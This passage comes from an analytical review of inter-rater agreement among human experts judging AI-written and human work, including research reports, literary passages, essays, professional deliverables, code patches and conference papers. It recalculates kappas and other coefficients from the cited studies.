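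Hwang and colleagues add that agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs earn half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Half credit can't produce that figure, because the experts fully agreed on 55% of pairs, and half credit on all the rest would raise the total only to 77.5%. Full credit would produce it if about 28% of pairs had one expert declaring a tie and the other picking a winner, and about 17% had the experts picking opposite winners. On that reading, when both experts picked a winner, they chose the same one at most 76% of the time, close to the 71% that Lv and colleagues found.

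Agreement also depended on which systems were being compared. It was 73.1% on pairs comparing the experts' favourite of the six systems with their least favourite, and 55.3% on pairs from two of the best. Hwang and colleagues also list agreement figures from other tests of AI-written research reports. Three range from 68% to 84%, and a fourth is a kappa of 0.87. They warn against comparing such numbers without knowing how each project treated ties and how similar its systems were.

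Raters can also agree closely when they give scores. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level reports, human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.81, and the raters ranked pairs of reports the same way 79% of the time. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 AI-written surveys of scientific literature, using a shared rubric that told them what to reward. Their average agreement scores were above 0.80 on all seven measures of academic value.

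Some projects average the experts' scores. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had three annotators with PhD-level training rate each of 72 reports from 1 to 10, and used the mean as the reference score. A report with scores of 4, 7 and 10 then gets the same reference score as one with three 7s, even though the experts disagree sharply about the first.

The table puts the main figures for overall preference on a common scale. The converted kappas are based on the assumption that there were no ties and that the judges favoured neither position.

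| Study | Judges | What they compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% | About 0.46, converted |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Trained raters | Summaries of 40 books | Nearly 80% | Just under 0.60, converted |
| Xu and colleagues | Experts in four fields | 80 pairs of long answers | Not given | 0.40 to 0.65 |
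| Lv and colleagues | Experts from a pool of 16 | 5,651 pairs of research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Five experts | 600 pairs of research reports, ties allowed | 55.0% | At most about 0.33 |
| *DEER* | Human raters | Research reports | 79% | About 0.58, converted |

Most of these kappas lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In a choice between two pieces of work where chance agreement is 50%, this corresponds to judges picking the same one 70% to 80% of the time. The range is surprisingly similar for summaries of a few dozen words and research reports that take 15 minutes to read. Each project chose how close in quality its pairs would be, so the range is not a fixed property of expert judgment.

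### Agreement on errors and agreement on merits

Experts can look up a fact, so we might expect them to agree more about factual errors than about what makes work useful. SummEval is the most direct test, because the same three experts scored the same summaries on several qualities. They agreed much more on whether a summary was faithful to its source than on whether it had selected the right content. *Rating Roulette* calculated alpha for each quality separately and reported 0.80 for consistency with the article, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance.

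Part of this gap may come from the systems. Most averaged above 4.6 out of 5 on consistency, but two averaged below 3.5. The set therefore contained some plainly unfaithful summaries, which would have raised agreement. Average relevance scores were closer together, between 3.15 and 4.27. Current models make fewer blatant errors, and experts might agree less about the subtle ones that remain.

Raw agreement would not help in comparing these qualities, because experts can give most summaries the same score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that the median of the three experts' fluency scores was 5 for 86% of the summaries.

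The same difficulty affects judgments of scientific claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessing comments from reviews of research papers agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was similar for both, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was higher for correctness, at 0.82 compared with 0.44. Because most of the comments were correct, whether the scientists agreed more on correctness than on significance depends on which coefficient is used.

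In the study of product summaries, raters agreed most on faithfulness and on whether a summary covered the main aspects of the product. They could check faithfulness against the product information and coverage against the reviews. In the first round, raters agreed less on coherence and specificity. This suggests that agreement depends more on whether raters have something definite to check the work against than on whether the question concerns facts or coverage.

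Lv and colleagues' results by subject fit this explanation. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Because the experts gave an overall preference in every subject, these results show that they agreed more in fields with more verifiable content, but not that they agreed about the facts.

The evidence therefore supports only a fairly narrow claim, that experts agree more on whether a summary is faithful to a text in front of them than on whether it selected the right content. For research reports, it is still uncertain whether experts agree more about errors than about usefulness. Hwang and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked experts to judge the relevance, coverage and citations of AI-written reports separately. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own scores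 for relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. But each question in that part of the study went to only one expert, so the study doesn't show whether a second expert would have found the same unsupported claims.

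## How far experts agree on essays and literary writing

In the largest recent experiment, trained readers agreed about literary passages at least as much as experts agree about research reports, while readers without the training hardly agreed. We might expect experts to agree less about literary prose than about summaries, because literary prose usually has no source to check it against.

### Trained and general readers

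*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with AI models. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the highest US degree in the field. Writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Each brief contained 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a summary of the required content. In one brief, for an imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh, the narrator buys a video recorder and replays news footage of the September 11 attacks.

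Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. For quality, they chose the better-written one. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers served as the trained readers but never judged their own work. The same pairs were also judged by 516 college-educated general readers. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged every pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgments.

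In 150 pairs, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the AI passage from the brief alone. In the other 90, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the complete works of one of 30 living authors. These models date from 2024, so the preferences are weak evidence of how well current models write.

| AI passages | Question | Kappa, trained readers | Kappa, general readers | Trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
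|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Style | 0.58 | 0.10 | About 29% | About 51% |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.41 | 0.08 | About 27% | About 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 0.54 | 0.26 | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 0.67 | 0.12 | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. On quality, the trained readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. This ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Because there were only two options, each of those odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing AI. Those odds are therefore 0.36, the square root of 0.13, so trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time.

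Trained readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did in all four comparisons. Training is the most obvious explanation, but the trained readers had also written passages to the same kind of brief, and they earned $75 or $100 for every ten judgments, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, a low threshold for up to 900 words of prose. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how carefully people read.

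The general readers' verdicts are still useful when averaged, despite a kappa of 0.08. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one reader's verdict, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers, compared with 0.68 for three trained readers. Researchers could build a fairly repeatable reference standard from either group, but the two standards would often conflict, because trained readers usually preferred the human writing and general readers leaned towards the AI writing.

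### The same readers with different texts

The trained readers' agreement on quality rose from 0.41 with prompted AI to 0.67 with fine-tuned AI. Their agreement on style fell from 0.58 to 0.54, a change too small to mean much.

Part of the rise in kappa for quality could be due to lopsided verdicts, since trained readers favoured the human passage in most of the prompted pairs. But raw agreement must have risen too, because a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to raw agreement of about 84%, while a kappa of 0.41 corresponds to 70% to 77%, depending on whether the researchers counted verdicts by the passage's position or by its authorship.

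This is surprising because the fine-tuned AI matched the human writers more closely, and readers usually disagree more when two texts are close in quality. Trained readers split 58 to 42 between the two, compared with 27 to 73 before fine-tuning. But the AI's text may have been clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others, which would make the overall split nearly even while readers could still easily agree on each pair.

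The design may also have contributed. Each fine-tuned passage appeared in three pairs, one with each human imitation of the same author, so one very good or very bad AI passage would have affected three pairs. The 90 pairs contained only 30 different AI passages, which makes the 0.67 less certain than it would be if each pair had used a different one. The fine-tuned pairs also covered fewer authors. The comparison therefore shows that agreement among the same 28 people can change a great deal with the texts, but not which difference between the texts was responsible.

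Another experiment links experts' verdicts more directly to differences in quality. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, asked nine professional writers to rank three versions of each AI-written passage. The researchers also scored each version with a model they had trained on experts' edits. When two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, a writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, a writer preferred it 80% of the time.

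These figures measure the writers' agreement with the model, but they also roughly indicate how often the writers would have agreed with one another. If the writers shared only the reactions that the model captures, two of them would agree on about half of the close pairs and 68% of the distant ones. The true figures are probably higher, since writers can share reactions that the model doesn't capture.

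### Why the groups chose differently

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave. They studied the same 28 trained readers but a smaller group of 131 general readers, with five judging each pair. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well, was well organised or was easy to follow, and often called a passage moving or beautiful without explaining why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

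In one pair of passages, a character named Kant announces in an email to family, friends and coworkers that he is gay. A trained reader and a general reader both noticed the second passage's conversational style. The trained reader preferred that passage because Kant's own voice came through in the narration, and because slang such as "turbocharged Like button" showed that he spends much of his life online. The general reader found the style an obstacle, had to reread the passage, and preferred the first for its simple, clear language.

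Another general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were "unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so this reader was objecting to a feature that a good imitation should have.

With prompted AI, the majority of trained readers preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of the 150 pairs, while the majority of general readers did so in 44%, so the two majorities disagreed on at least 58 pairs. If an assisted judge had rated the same pairs, her score could have differed by 39 percentage points or more depending on which group supplied the reference. A different set of five general readers would probably have reversed some of their group's majorities, because these readers agreed so little. But the larger group of 516 also leaned towards AI, so the lean was not a fluke.

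On style, trained readers preferred the human imitations, and general readers had no clear preference. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its imitations on both questions.

### Better judgment or a shared taste

The trained readers may agree because they see more in a text, or because their teachers taught them to like the same things. The style question is the better test, because readers could compare both imitations with the original. General readers had the same original but reached a kappa of only 0.10 for prompted AI, against 0.58 for trained readers. Taste alone does not easily explain the trained readers' agreement, since the task was to recognise a resemblance, although a shared dislike of AI prose probably contributed.

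Trained readers chose a prompted passage less often the more strongly a software detector classified it as AI-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to the detector's score. So training seems to have helped people notice stock phrasing, but this doesn't settle how much stock phrasing should count against a passage.

Literary judgement is partly a matter of convention. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traces how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Two trained readers who judged an imitation of Annie Ernaux both faulted the same passage for explaining too much. They may well have been right, but followers of "show, don't tell" would make the same criticism, and readers from another tradition might value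 the explanation. All 28 trained readers lived in the United States, and most came from a small number of programmes, so shared schooling could explain part of their agreement.

The writers became less sure of their standards. A few weeks after the judging, the researchers interviewed 21 of them and showed them pairs in which they had preferred the AI's passage. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Several doubted whether they could still recognise good writing. These doubts are hard to interpret because the writers already knew that an AI had written the passages they preferred, and they may have been looking for reasons to disown their choices.

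On balance, the evidence suggests that experts agree on style because they judge it better, and on quality because they share a standard. Whether that standard is the right one depends on who the writing is for. A publisher of literary fiction has more reason to use it than someone writing for the general public. A useful test would be to ask experienced editors from other countries or genres to judge the same pairs. If they agreed with the original experts, the teaching of a few programmes would be a less likely explanation.

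### Single qualities of stories and arguments

Asking experts about one quality at a time does not reliably make them agree. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues recruited ten creative writers to assess 48 stories by professional authors and AI models. The writers used 14 pass/fail tests that the researchers had adapted from a well-known test of creative thinking. The AI stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professional ones.

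*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists the kappas for these tests. Agreement was highest on theme (0.66), followed by the ending (0.48) and the characters' voices (0.44). It was 0.31 on character development and 0.27 on both coherence and exposition. These figures are low for a set that mixed professional stories with much weaker ones. Three writers judging only professional stories might agree even less.

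The list comes from a survey of published research on human agreement by Spangher and colleagues. They mainly study how well one language model can convey a concept to another, using criteria from public rubrics and style guides for creative writing, humour, news and other fields. For a human comparison, they had an AI agent search for studies of human agreement on the same criteria, and they checked the figures it found against the papers.

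Agreement was high (0.80 or above) for 4% of the 679 criteria that models can already convey or probably will as they improve, moderate for 43% and low (below 0.40) for 53%. For the 37 criteria that models struggle to convey, the shares were 22%, 54% and 24%. These percentages are a poor guide to how often experts disagree, because the survey matched some studies to many criteria each. The story tests alone account for 131 of the 357 low results in the larger group, and without them the low share would be about 41%. Most matches are also loose. For example, a study of whether people find a joke funny may stand in for a criterion about one part of the joke.

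Three trained coders reached an alpha of 0.82 on whether a television scene contained parody, while three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes reached a kappa of only 0.19. Deciding whether a text contains a feature is usually easier than deciding how good it is, particularly when coders work from fixed definitions. Spangher and colleagues note that most of the high agreement figures come from such coders.

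Some high figures also describe the combined ratings of a panel rather than one expert's ratings. The combined ratings of ten poets who judged the creativity of 205 poems had a reliability of 0.83, which the survey counts as high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one poet's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.33, close to the 0.29 to 0.37 that the survey gives for screenplay scores on the Black List, a script evaluation service.

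Agreement is similarly low on argument quality, which matters more for essays. The survey cites a 2017 study by Wachsmuth and colleagues in which seven raters reached an alpha of at most 0.22 on the relevant qualities, including how effective an argument was. The pair of experts who agreed most reached only 0.35 to 0.39. This suggests that experts disagree about persuasive writing as well as literary writing, even though persuasive writing gives them claims and evidence to examine.

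### Marking essays

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), many judges graded the same papers by students entering college. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers, so the reliability of a single grade was below 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would require averaging the grades of at least four readers.

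However, an earlier study found considerable agreement between readers. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed the correlations between 20 readers' grades for 38 essays. They also found three weak groupings of readers, which could reflect different schools of thought about good essays or be due to chance.

The two results are compatible. Suppose 45% of the variation in grades reflects differences between the essays and the rest is specific to each reader. Any two readers' grades would then have a correlation of about 0.45, and an analysis of 20 readers would show a strong common standard. But a student's grade would depend more on the reader than on the essay.

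Later examiners agreed more closely by setting every student the same question and grading in controlled sessions. Some exam boards also treat a senior examiner's mark as definitive. Agreement reached in these ways partly shows how well readers can learn a standard, as it did with Stiennon and colleagues' freelancers.

Readers who share a rubric can still agree on little beyond the total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed scores from three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature, who graded six student essays and 24 AI essays out of 100 using 16 criteria they had helped to choose. The reliability of one reader's score, measured as absolute agreement, was 0.61 for the total, but only 0.19 for creative content, 0.16 for creative expression and 0.09 for natural Korean phrasing. The confidence intervals for the last three included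 zero.

The readers disagreed about which essays had more natural phrasing, as well as by how much. On average, one reader scored the students below every model, and another scored them above every model. The low agreement figures for creativity are harder to interpret because most essays received no points for it, so the scores varied little.

The total was more reliable partly because all three readers scored the AI essays higher, by 18 points on average. Nearly half of that gap came from spelling and suitably formal register. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling, while the students averaged about 5 out of 10. The readers also recorded whether they thought a student or an AI wrote each essay, and those guesses may have influenced their scores. An experiment that used these totals as its reference standard could therefore reward an assisted judge for noticing correct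 spelling, even if she could not tell which essays were original.

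## How far experts agree on code, research papers and professional documents

Experts who give an overall verdict on professional documents, code or research papers agree at best about as often as experts who compare summaries or research reports, even though such work usually gives them more to check than an essay does. A budget has to add up, a program has to run, and an experiment has to support the paper's conclusion. Experts agree much more often on narrow factual questions about the work.

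### Professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote each task based on something they had produced at work. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation were given the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

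The researchers scored an expert's verdict as 1 if she preferred the AI's deliverable to a professional's, 0 if she preferred the professional's, and 0.5 if she called it a tie. They defined the agreement between two experts as

A = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are the two experts' scores for the same AI deliverable. Identical verdicts count as 1 and opposite verdicts as 0. If one expert calls a tie and the other picks a side, the pair counts as 0.5. Agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an AI grader based on GPT-5, a gap that does not by itself show that the grader is nearly as good as an expert.

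How much of the 70.8% agreement is due to chance depends on how often the experts gave each verdict. Suppose they preferred the AI's work 40% of the time, the professional's 50% of the time, and called a tie 10% of the time. These shares are illustrative, but they are close to the result for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Two experts with unrelated opinions would then pick opposite sides in 40% of cases (2 × 0.4 × 0.5), each of which counts as a full disagreement. In another 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), one would call a tie and the other would pick a side, which counts as half a disagreement. Chance agreement is therefore 1 − 0.40 − 0.09, or 51%, and the agreement score corrected for chance is (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.40.

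Weighted kappa was designed for ordered scores, and with linear weights it is the calculation above, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and similar coefficients less suitable here because the scores are ordered. The true figure may be lower than 0.40, because the 70.8% agreement also covers weaker models, which won less often. With 25% wins, 10% ties and 65% losses, chance agreement would be 58.5% and the corrected figure about 0.30.

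Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers say this is because experts could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's and because they seldom preferred it. Only the first reason means that experts were better at judging the work. If they preferred a weak model's deliverable 10% of the time and called a tie 5% of the time, they would reach 78% agreement by chance. Raw agreement is therefore likely to fall as models catch up with professionals, even if experts judge just as carefully.

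The experts may also have guessed which deliverables came from AI, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. If the experts shared a dislike of AI work, recognising it would have made them agree more often.

### Ties and narrower questions

Agreement in newer tests is similar when ties are counted the same way. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on remote work, evaluators compared pairs of AI deliverables from the point of view of a reasonable client. Two evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and preferred different deliverables 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one called a tie and the other preferred one of the deliverables. Counting each of those cases as half an agreement raises the rate to 75.5%.

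In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), two senior financial experts independently compared each pair of AI answers to finance questions, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed 71% of the time. This measure is stricter than Patwardhan and colleagues' because a tie counted as agreement only if both experts chose it.

| Study | What the judges compared | Same verdict | With half credit for ties |
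|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | AI and human deliverables | Not given | 70.8% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Two AI deliverables | 56.9% | 75.5%, converted |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Two AI answers | 71% | At least 71% |

The evaluators in *Remote Labor Index* also decided whether an AI's work was good enough to accept, and agreed 94.4% of the time. This agreement could be mostly chance, because evaluators who each accepted only 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

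In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts judged each piece of work against separate criteria, such as containing a required field or giving a calculated value within a set tolerance. By the formula from GDPval, they agreed 99.8% of the time, against 57.6% expected by chance. The researchers had written the criteria as objective checks, so this result does not show that the same experts would agree on which of two documents to send to a client.

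An expert who gives an overall verdict may also forget checks that every colleague would consider essential. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers compared pairs of AI deliverables without knowing which models had produced them. When later asked about criteria they might have overlooked, many acknowledged missing critical ones, including whether the key values in a spreadsheet were formulas or typed-in numbers, which do not change when an assumption changes. Two bankers could agree that formulas are essential and still prefer different spreadsheets because only one of them had clicked on the cells.

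Experts can also differ in what they set out to check. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), business experts wrote their own marking schemes and independently scored the same AI answers to questions about business cases. The schemes varied in length, which the researchers attributed to the subjectivity of grading open-ended cases, even with a shared reference solution.

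### When two experts do the same task

Experts can disagree about the answer itself as well as about the quality of someone else's. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied spreadsheets that professional analysts had built to value companies for real clients. For the 65 companies that had two or three independent spreadsheets, they treated one analyst's spreadsheet as the answer key and graded another's against it on up to nine quantities. For example, a revenue forecast had to be within 5% of the key, and an estimated share price within 10%.

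The median score was 0.33, so in a typical comparison one analyst matched the other on about a third of the quantities. Even with tolerances four times as wide, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70.

Timing probably explains some of the differences, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Analysts can look up the risk-free rate (the return on a very safe investment), yet it matched in only 66% of comparisons. They may have built their spreadsheets on different dates or chosen different bonds. However, the median was still 0.33 among spreadsheets based on the same financial year's data, and none of the 14 share-price comparisons in that group came within 10%.

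Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less on quantities that require more judgment. The risk-free rate matched most often, and the discount rate, which analysts use to convert future cash into today's value, matched least often, at 13%. This ranking depended partly on how strict each tolerance was. When the tolerances were three times as wide, the discount rate matched more often than the share price or long-term growth, and revenue forecasts fell from second place to fifth. The risk-free rate stayed first, so the general pattern is plausible, but the exact order is unreliable.

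The 0.33 shows how badly a good analyst could score if researchers used one colleague's figures as the reference standard. It doesn't measure how often experts agree about quality, because these analysts never judged one another's work. Two of them could reach different share prices and still consider each other's valuations competent.

### Verdicts on code

A code reviewer usually decides whether to accept a change and lists the problems with it. Reviewers may largely agree on the decision but not on the problems, or the reverse.

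Code reviewers on open-source projects often disagree about the same proposed change, or patch. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, which makes cloud-computing software, and Qt, which makes tools for building applications. Reviewers on these projects can approve a patch with a score of +2, block it with −2, or give a weaker score. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions in the study received both positive and negative scores.

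In one case from Qt, the first reviewer gave a patch +2. Another reviewer then gave it −2, arguing that the change had to cover more before the project could accept it. They discussed this for five days without agreeing. The patch's author took no part in the discussion, abandoned the patch a month later, and never submitted another to that part of Qt.

These figures can't be converted into a kappa, because reviewers can see earlier scores and often choose which patches to review. Their verdicts are therefore neither independent nor a random sample. Even when positive and negative scores were equally strong, the projects eventually integrated the patch 71% of the time on average, often after the author had revised it. A reviewer who rejects the first revision and accepts the third may still think the first should have been rejected.

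*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a more controlled test by the research organisation METR. It asked four maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, to review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know where the patches came from, and they accepted 68% of them (95% confidence interval about 55% to 81%).

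Many of the rejections must have been narrow. On average, the maintainers rated the patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way. They may also have been stricter than the original reviewers, because they were reviewing old code without the usual automated checks and their projects' standards may have changed. On the other hand, they may have recognised some patches and remembered that the project had accepted them. Kappa isn't informative here because every patch had the same original verdict.

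*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, reports much closer agreement. Two engineers independently compared pairs of AI attempts at the same task and preferred the same attempt in 14 of 15 pairs. However, the pairs came from only five tasks. Even if all 15 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 68% to nearly 100%.

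### Different lists of defects

Two reviewers can produce very different lists of problems even when everything they report is correct. Suppose a code change contains ten problems and each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of noticing each one. On average, each reviewer will list four problems and miss six. Together they will find 6.4, but only 1.6 of those, or a quarter, will appear on both lists. Both reviewers will probably still ask for changes.

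Reviewers also disagree because they know different things. In one *sudo L7* task, a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. The app could already do this, but Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for it, and its work passed 267 tests. A reviewer who read only the new code might ask for a missing check or a clearer variable name, whereas one who knew the rest of the app would ask why anyone needed the new code. Both reviews could be justified even though they shared no comments.

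Reviewers can also discuss the same issue and reach opposite verdicts. The two Qt reviewers both discussed the scope of the patch, but they disagreed about whether the issue was serious enough to block the change.

Kappa does not work for open-ended lists of defects because it requires a count of the cases in which both reviewers said no, and nobody can count the defects that neither reviewer reported. Researchers can get around this by planting known bugs or by giving every reviewer the same list of statements to assess. A fixed list tests whether reviewers agree about a problem once someone has pointed it out, but not whether they would have found it themselves.

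With such a list, the two engineers in the study by Heiner and colleagues agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts. This is well below the 99.8% in *MKA*, probably because many of the criteria called for judgment, such as whether an agent had questioned a flawed assumption or avoided needless complexity. The 85% may overstate independent agreement, because when three AI graders had all given the same verdict, both engineers saw it before deciding.

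The same study gives some evidence that graders can agree on most criteria and still disagree about which attempt is better overall. One AI grader, GPT-6 Astra, agreed with the first engineer on 86% of the criteria, slightly more often than the second engineer did. But it preferred the same attempt as the first engineer in only 9 of the 15 pairs, while the second engineer did so in 14.

Agreement on reported problems can be much lower. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an automated system looked for mismatches between 18 programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, and the documents describing them. Five specialists separately reviewed 24 of its findings. On the 18 findings that all five decided, pairs of specialists agreed 61% of the time on average, Fleiss's kappa was 0.13, and only six decisions were unanimous. The specialists were looking at the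 same quoted passages and source code, so failure to notice a finding can't explain their disagreement.

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) found similarly weak agreement about whether a change came with evidence of adequate testing. Two raters labelled 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) at four levels, from individual functions up to the user's requirements, with a kappa of 0.154. The labels leave a lot to interpretation. For example, a bug fix might mention the problem it solves but include no new test, so a rater has to decide whether an existing test covers the changed code.

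Dautovi and Wu wanted to use the human labels to check an automated tool, which matched the adjudicated labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the level. The tool may have been poor, but the researchers concluded that the raters agreed too little for the labels to reliably establish its accuracy.

### Research papers and duplicate committees

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is correct, new and important. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how far its committees agree by sending about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, usually at least three per paper, and an area chair who oversaw them. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment in 2014, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second, run in 2021, in *Has the Machine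 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 | 203 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 77% |
| Chance agreement | 61% | 65% |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The two committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly because both rejected most of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, a rejected paper would have had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other committee.

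The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement because they include, as agreed rejections, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those papers, kappa is about 0.31.

Some of the disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as borderline, and disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if those decisions count as compatible with the next category up or down. But in 24 cases, every reviewer on one committee favoured accepting the paper and every reviewer on the other favoured rejecting it. Few disagreements came from one committee finding a fatal flaw that the other had missed. The organisers planned to accept any paper that either committee had accepted unless it had such a flaw, and they rejected only four papers for that reason.

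Committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Kappa for this choice was about 0.08. Area chairs and organisers also considered how much a paper would interest a broad audience, so the choice was not purely about scientific quality. Still, the result suggests that experts who can agree on which papers to reject may have much more trouble agreeing on which are the best.

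### How much one reviewer's score depends on the reviewer

Cortes and Lawrence divided each review score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed differences in generosity, shared quality made up about half of the remaining variance, or 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27).

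The figure of 0.50 is the reliability of a single review, while 0.55 is the correlation between the two committees' average scores, each based on about three reviews. The paper treats these figures as consistent, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three reviews should have a correlation of about 0.75 if each review has a reliability of 0.50. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one review. In 2021, the committees' average scores before discussion had a correlation of 0.575, which implies a reliability of about 0.31.

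On these figures, the individual reviewer accounts for about 70% of the variation in calibrated scores, rather than half. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, which may bring their scores closer together for reasons that a separate committee wouldn't share. In the model, this agreement would count as the paper's quality.

The lower estimate fits the evidence from journals. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40), and the mean kappa was 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21). The two means come from different sets of results, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the choice of measure matters. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, which suggests that small studies that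 found low agreement may have gone unpublished and that the averages may be too high.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* challenges this view. It found that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. It used an alternative to Cohen's kappa and argued that the usual coefficient makes peer review look less reliable than it is. The same dispute arises whenever one verdict dominates. The NeurIPS results are harder to dismiss on these grounds because they include the full counts, which show that about half of the accepted papers would have changed, regardless of the coefficient used.

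Citations provide an outside check on reviewers' scores, although they measure influence more than quality. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between scores and later citations among 414 papers accepted in 2014. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation among them.

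Grant reviewers also disagree, and their backgrounds explain little of it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, along with features of the applications and the review process. Several of these factors were associated with disagreement, but most of the effects were small.

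### Research written by AI

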